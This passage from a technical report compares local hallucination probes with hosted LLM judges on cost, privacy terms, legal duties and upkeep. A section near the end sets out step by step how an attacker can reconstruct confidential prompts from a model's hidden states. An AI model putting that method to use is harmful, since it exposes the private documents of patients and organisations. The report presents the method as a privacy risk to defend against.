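The break-even volume is the monthly cost of the local system divided by the judge's price per check. The example local system costs about $4,050 a month for one GPU, labels and an engineer's time. The next table uses the judge prices for a 10-token verdict.

| Judge | Break-even counting only the GPU | Break-even counting GPU, labels and staff |
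|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | 56,000 checks a month | 250,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol | 220,000 | 990,000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | 4.5 million | about 39 million |

If the judge writes 400 tokens, the break-even volumes in the first two rows fall by about half.

The last figure needs a different calculation because one GPU, even running nonstop, could complete only about 14.6 million of these checks a month. If GPUs are busy half the time, each additional million checks costs $125 in rental and saves $205 in fees, a net saving of $80. Recovering the $3,140 for labels and staff then takes about 39 million checks a month. On these assumptions, the local detector never becomes cheaper than JEV, because renting GPUs for a million checks costs $125 and JEV's fee is $84.

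Staff time makes up about three quarters of the $4,050, so it affects the result more than the GPU's price does. A team that already runs open models may need very little extra work and could break even close to the figures in the first column. For a team without that experience, staff time could cost far more than $3,000 a month, at least at first.

Running the checks as overnight audits lowers the cost of both approaches, because the organisation can rent a GPU only for the hours it needs and judge calls qualify for the batch discount. With the same labels and staff time, the break-even point against Claude Sonnet 5.5 is about 1.6 million checks a month.

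Falling API prices would raise all these break-even volumes. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less. A 20% price cut raises the break-even volume by 25%. Cheaper GPUs would lower the break-even volumes, but they would not reduce the cost of the engineer.

### Sending only some answers to a judge

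A mixed system runs the extractor on every answer and pays for a judge only when the extractor flags one. If the judge sees a share *f* of the answers, then

cost per check = extractor's cost + *f* × judge's price

The share depends on the detector, the threshold and the hallucination rate. The hypothetical detector from the base-rate example would flag 25.5% of answers at GPT-4's hallucination rate of 9.3%. The table gives the judge's fees for a million answers, assuming the judge writes 400 tokens about each answer it receives.

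| Share sent to the judge | Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,600 | $400 |
| 25.5% | $8,160 | $2,040 |
| 100% | $32,000 | $8,000 |

Most users would also get their answers sooner. If the extractor takes 0.18 seconds and the judge takes 4, about three quarters of answers take only 0.18 seconds, and the average is 1.2 seconds. Flagged answers take 4.18 seconds, slightly longer than with the judge alone. Hallucinations that the extractor misses never reach the judge, so accuracy can fall.

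Another option is to send the judge only the answers on which the first detector is least certain. Li, Miao and colleagues simulated this on HaluEval with JEV as the first detector and GPT-6 Astra as the second. GPT-6 Astra received 17% of the answers, and the combination kept 99.8% of that model's accuracy at 20% of its fee. The approach saved only a quarter of the fee on harder tasks, where the judges had to choose the correct one of two responses. The first detector was uncertain more often on these tasks, so 74% of cases went to the second, and the median delay fell only from 1.91 seconds to 1.87.

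No test found so far uses a small extractor to screen cases for a proprietary judge in hallucination detection. The closest evidence comes from work on detecting misuse of AI models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites work by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues in which a probe passed selected cases to a language-model classifier. The combination kept most of the classifier's performance and cost little more than the probe alone.

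Combining a local detector with an LLM judge has a higher break-even volume than using the detector alone, because some answers still incur the judge's fees. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 writing 400 tokens per check, replacing the judge completely saves money above about 510,000 checks a month. If 25.5% of answers still go to the judge, the break-even volume rises to 680,000.

At lower volumes, a cheap hosted model could do the first check instead of the local extractor. For a million answers, Claude Haiku 5.5 would cost $205, and sending 25.5% of them to Claude Sonnet 5.5 would add $2,040, for a total of about $2,250. With the local extractor, the total would be about $6,090, including labels and staff.

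## What changes for privacy and upkeep when the check runs locally?

A local check keeps the question, the answer and the retrieved documents away from a judge's provider. The gain is small if the same provider's model generated the answer, because the provider already has all three. Any open-weight model run on the organisation's own hardware gives the same privacy, including one prompted as a judge, so privacy alone doesn't justify training a probe. A provider can also change or retire its judge, whereas a local probe keeps working until someone changes the extractor or its settings.

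### What does the judge's provider receive?

To check the Jeep answer, a judge needs the driver's question, the answer and some pages of a published manual, none of which is secret. In a hospital, the three texts might be a doctor's question about a dose, a one-sentence reply and several pages of a patient's record. The documents are often the most sensitive part, and they usually contain much more than the answer uses.

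If an OpenAI model wrote the answer, OpenAI already received the pages in the original prompt, so a local check avoids only the second copy that an OpenAI judge would receive. The local check protects more when the generator also runs locally, or when the judge would come from a different company. It can also matter when both models come from the same company, because terms vary by model. For example, an organisation could generate answers with Claude Sonnet 5.5 under an agreement that Anthropic stores nothing. Using Claude Fable 5.2 as the judge would normally mean accepting storage, because Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for text sent to that model.

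Belikova and colleagues give privacy as one reason to use local extractors, saying that companies often cannot send sensitive data to outside services. They did not examine how often this is true, which depends on the provider's terms and the law.

### What do the providers keep?

These are the main providers' usual terms for paying business customers in late 2026:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud, for Gemini |
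|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on customers' text | only if they opt in | only with permission | only with permission |
| Usual storage | up to 30 days | up to 30 days | cache of up to 24 hours; flagged prompts up to 90 days |
| Zero retention | with approval | by agreement, for most models | customer must change some settings |

OpenAI's 30-day retention applies to logs that help it detect abuse, which may include prompts and replies. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* promises deletion within 30 days, while its *API and data retention* says that, by default, it retains conversation content only for its most capable models. A customer who relies on the second, stricter promise should have it in the contract. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* explains how to turn off the cache. Google Cloud's 90-day logs apply to customers on its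 standard online terms, while those with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default.

Overnight audits can't combine batch discounts with zero data retention at either OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI keeps batch data until the customer deletes it, and Anthropic keeps it for 29 days. If Anthropic's safety systems flag a conversation, the company may keep the text for up to two years, even under a zero-retention agreement.

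Buying a model through another company can also change the terms. Google Cloud logs all prompts and replies for Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models for up to 30 days unless the customer gets an exemption. An exemption for OpenAI's own service does not apply on Google Cloud. Free services can be much less private. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), human reviewers could read text sent to the unpaid service, and Google told users not to submit anything confidential.

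A provider may store text in one region and process it in another. OpenAI offers storage in ten regions but regional processing only in the United States, Europe and, for a few models, the United Arab Emirates. A British customer's text can therefore be stored in the United Kingdom but processed elsewhere. Anthropic's own service can limit processing to the United States and stores data only there, according to Anthropic's *Data residency*. European customers can use Claude through a cloud platform with a regional endpoint, which keeps both storage and processing in the chosen region, according to Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are*. Mistral offers processing in the European Union or the United States, according to its *Regional inference*.

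### What does the law require?

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, applies to personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. This includes a customer's repair history but not a page of a car manual. The *controller* is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, and a *processor* is a company that handles it on the controller's behalf, such as the provider of an LLM judge.

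The controller and the processor need a binding contract. Under it, according to the law firm White & Case, the processor must act only on the controller's documented instructions, bind its staff to confidentiality, keep the data secure, follow the rules on subcontractors and help the controller when people exercise their rights over their data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) warns that a processor working inside Europe may still face demands under another country's law, and says the parties should consider conflicts with foreign law before they sign.

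The US health-privacy law HIPAA covers most healthcare providers and insurers. They may send patient data to a cloud service if they sign a *business associate agreement* with it. The law firm Hunton explains that this agreement sets out how the service may use the data and requires the service to protect them. The service must also report breaches of unsecured data. OpenAI and Anthropic offer such agreements, but not for every feature. For example, Anthropic excludes batch processing.

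These duties can also apply when the check runs on rented hardware. HHS, the US health department, says that a company storing encrypted patient data is a business associate even if it has no key to read them. A hospital that runs its extractor on a rented GPU therefore needs an agreement with the company that hosts the GPU. Under the GDPR, that company is normally a processor. An organisation that runs the extractor on its own hardware avoids involving another company, but it still has to control access to the data and delete them when required.

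### Options between a hosted judge and a local probe

A *zero-retention contract* limits what the provider keeps, but the provider's servers still have to process the text. OpenAI promises in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) not to keep prompts or replies after processing a request, except for images flagged as possible child abuse material. It reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a customer for a given model after written notice.

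A *private cloud* keeps the text with a company that may already store the organisation's documents. Amazon Bedrock, for example, runs other companies' models on Amazon's servers. According to AWS's *Data retention*, a Bedrock customer can choose a setting under which Amazon writes no prompts or replies to lasting storage and shares none with the model's developer. Claude Opus 4.8 works with this setting, but Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 do not, because they require up to 30 days of storage and permission for Amazon staff to review the text. Bedrock blocks requests to those two models when the setting is on, which prevents someone from sending them confidential text by mistake.

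*Redaction* removes identifying details before the text leaves the organisation, but it can also remove the evidence of a hallucination. If the record says that Dr Brown prescribed a drug and the answer says Dr Patel did, replacing both names with "[DOCTOR]" hides the error. Giving each person a separate code, such as "Person 1" and "Person 2", keeps the error visible. But if the software fails to recognise that "Dr Brown" and "J. Brown" are the same person, it creates a contradiction that was not in the original. No test found so far measures how redaction affects a judge's accuracy.

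The legal benefit of redaction depends on how thorough it is. Under HIPAA, a company that receives only properly de-identified data is not a business associate. Under the GDPR, coded text is still personal data for an organisation that can reverse the codes.

The last option is a larger *open-weight judge* on the organisation's own hardware. It is as private as a probe, needs no training labels and can explain its verdicts, but it needs more computing power. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter judge take up 140 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so it needs several data-centre GPUs. A smaller judge may be enough, since Qwen3.5-9B ranked answers to RAGTruth questions better than every extractor tested against it. An organisation whose only concern is privacy should therefore try an open judge before labelling hundreds of answers for a probe. Google Cloud also hosts open models with prompt logging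 off by default, which avoids buying GPUs but sends the text to Google.

### Can someone recover the text from hidden states?

An extractor turns text into hidden states, long lists of numbers that look meaningless, but someone who obtains them may be able to reconstruct the text. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) cites recent work finding that different inputs produce different hidden states, so recovery is possible in principle.

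Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, showed that it also works in practice. When the attacker has the model's weights, the attack has three steps:

1. Start with a guess at the input embeddings, the lists of numbers with which the model represents the tokens before its first layer.
2. Run the guess through the model as far as the leaked layer, compare the result with the leaked hidden states, and adjust the guess to reduce the difference. Repeat this many times.
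3. Replace each embedding with the real token whose embedding is most similar.

An attacker with the extractor's weights can search for the prompt that produced its hidden states. For deeper layers, limiting the guesses to combinations of a fixed set of embeddings makes the search easier. This method recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from a middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a token F1 of 86.88 out of 100. An attacker without the weights can instead train a second model to translate hidden states back into text, which reached 81.6 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens. Anyone can download the weights of an open extractor, so an attacker who knows which one an organisation uses could choose the first method.

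The researchers tried four defences, including added noise and lower numerical precision, but none stopped the second attack without badly reducing the model's usefulness. The last layer may be no safer than a middle one. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) tested GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, and concluded that its last-layer states are as sensitive as the original text. Recovering text from output scores alone is much harder. Skapars and colleagues' method recovered natural text of at most 17 tokens.

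These attacks on hidden states used a separate state for every token, while the Grounding Probe needs only their average over the answer. A 200-token answer becomes one list of numbers instead of 200, which should make exact recovery harder. But Dong and colleagues cite earlier attacks on sentence embeddings, which are often averages too, so averaging is not a reliable defence. The average could also reveal something about the source, because the extractor reads the source before the answer. No study found so far tests an attack on the averaged states that a hallucination probe uses.

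The safest practice is to delete the hidden states as soon as the probe has scored them. If a team saves them for training, it should protect them like the original documents. A detector built on TabPFN uses the labelled training rows for every prediction, so the team has to keep and protect those features for as long as it uses the detector. Sending hidden states to an outside company for scoring can still expose the prompts. Dong and colleagues consider an outside auditor who receives hidden states to look for factual errors and reconstructs the prompts from them.

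### What can break?

A provider can withdraw a proprietary judge. Anthropic already lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 as deprecated, and OpenAI shut down its whole video service in September 2026. OpenAI offers dated versions of some models, such as the March 2026 version of GPT-5.4-mini, so that customers can avoid being moved to a newer version without warning. When the version does change, the team has to rerun the judge on its labelled test answers and recheck the threshold. The team may also need a new prompt, since the best prompt differed between models in tests by Volodichev and colleagues.

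Privacy terms can change just as quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic made 30-day data retention mandatory for Claude Fable 5. It began to relax this rule after businesses complained, as Willing (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The headline overstated the change. When Fable 5.2 appeared in November, Anthropic still required 30 days by default, though eligible customers could get a temporary exemption for internal applications. Anthropic is also introducing a system that lets customers keep the stored text on cloud infrastructure they control.

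A downloaded extractor stays the same until its owner replaces it, but the probe is still sensitive to how the extractor runs. The precision mismatch that Rathmayr and colleagues introduced by accident lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16. A loss of 0.02 would be tolerable, but a loss of 0.16 would take the probe on Qwen2.5 3B from 0.879 to about 0.72, roughly what a detector could score on RAGTruth using only the identity of the generator that wrote each answer.

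The probe's standardisation step can turn small numerical differences into large ones. Suppose one entry of the hidden state has a standard deviation of 0.02 in the training data. If a change of precision shifts that entry by 0.01, its standardised value moves by 0.5. Similar shifts in many of the 2,048 entries could add up to a very different score.

A mismatch may not cause an error message, because the probe still returns a number between 0 and 1. A simple safeguard is to save the probe's scores for about 50 fixed answers, then rescore those answers after every software or hardware change and compare the results. Moving to another machine doesn't always cause problems. When Rathmayr and colleagues repeated the extraction on a rented A100, the probe's AUROC was unchanged to four decimal places.

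Replacing the extractor means fitting a new probe. This takes little GPU time, but if the model's design is unfamiliar, it also requires a one-time search for the best layer. Rathmayr and colleagues expect that an old probe would not work on a new extractor because the two models' hidden states are not aligned, but they did not test this.

When a team upgrades its extractor, it can train a new probe without new labels if it still has the labelled answers and their source documents. Keeping those documents can conflict with privacy, since the team may have promised to delete them. Saved hidden states can't replace them because they come from the old extractor. A team that expects to upgrade should build part of its training set from documents it can keep.

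### A reason or a number

An LLM judge's output can include an explanation that the manual does not list "Hey Chrysler" as a command, along with the passage that lists the real ones. The Grounding Probe might return only a score of 0.8, so a reviewer has to find the problem. In long documents, finding it can take most of the reviewer's time. In the earlier example with a base rate of 9.3%, the detector flagged 255 of 1,000 answers. Reviewing them at four minutes each takes 17 hours. If written explanations halved that time, they would save more than eight hours.

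An LLM judge's explanation can be wrong and may not describe how the model reached its verdict, but it is still useful if it includes a specific claim and a quote from the source, because the reviewer can check both quickly. LettuceDetect provides part of this benefit locally by highlighting suspicious words, but without an explanation of what is wrong with them.

An organisation can also run a probe on every answer and use a local open-weight judge to explain only the flagged ones. With a proprietary judge instead, about a quarter of the answers in the example would leave the organisation along with their documents. The probe's output doesn't include a reason for the flag, so the judge may point to a different problem or find none. Finding none doesn't prove that the answer is supported, because the judge may have missed what the probe detected.
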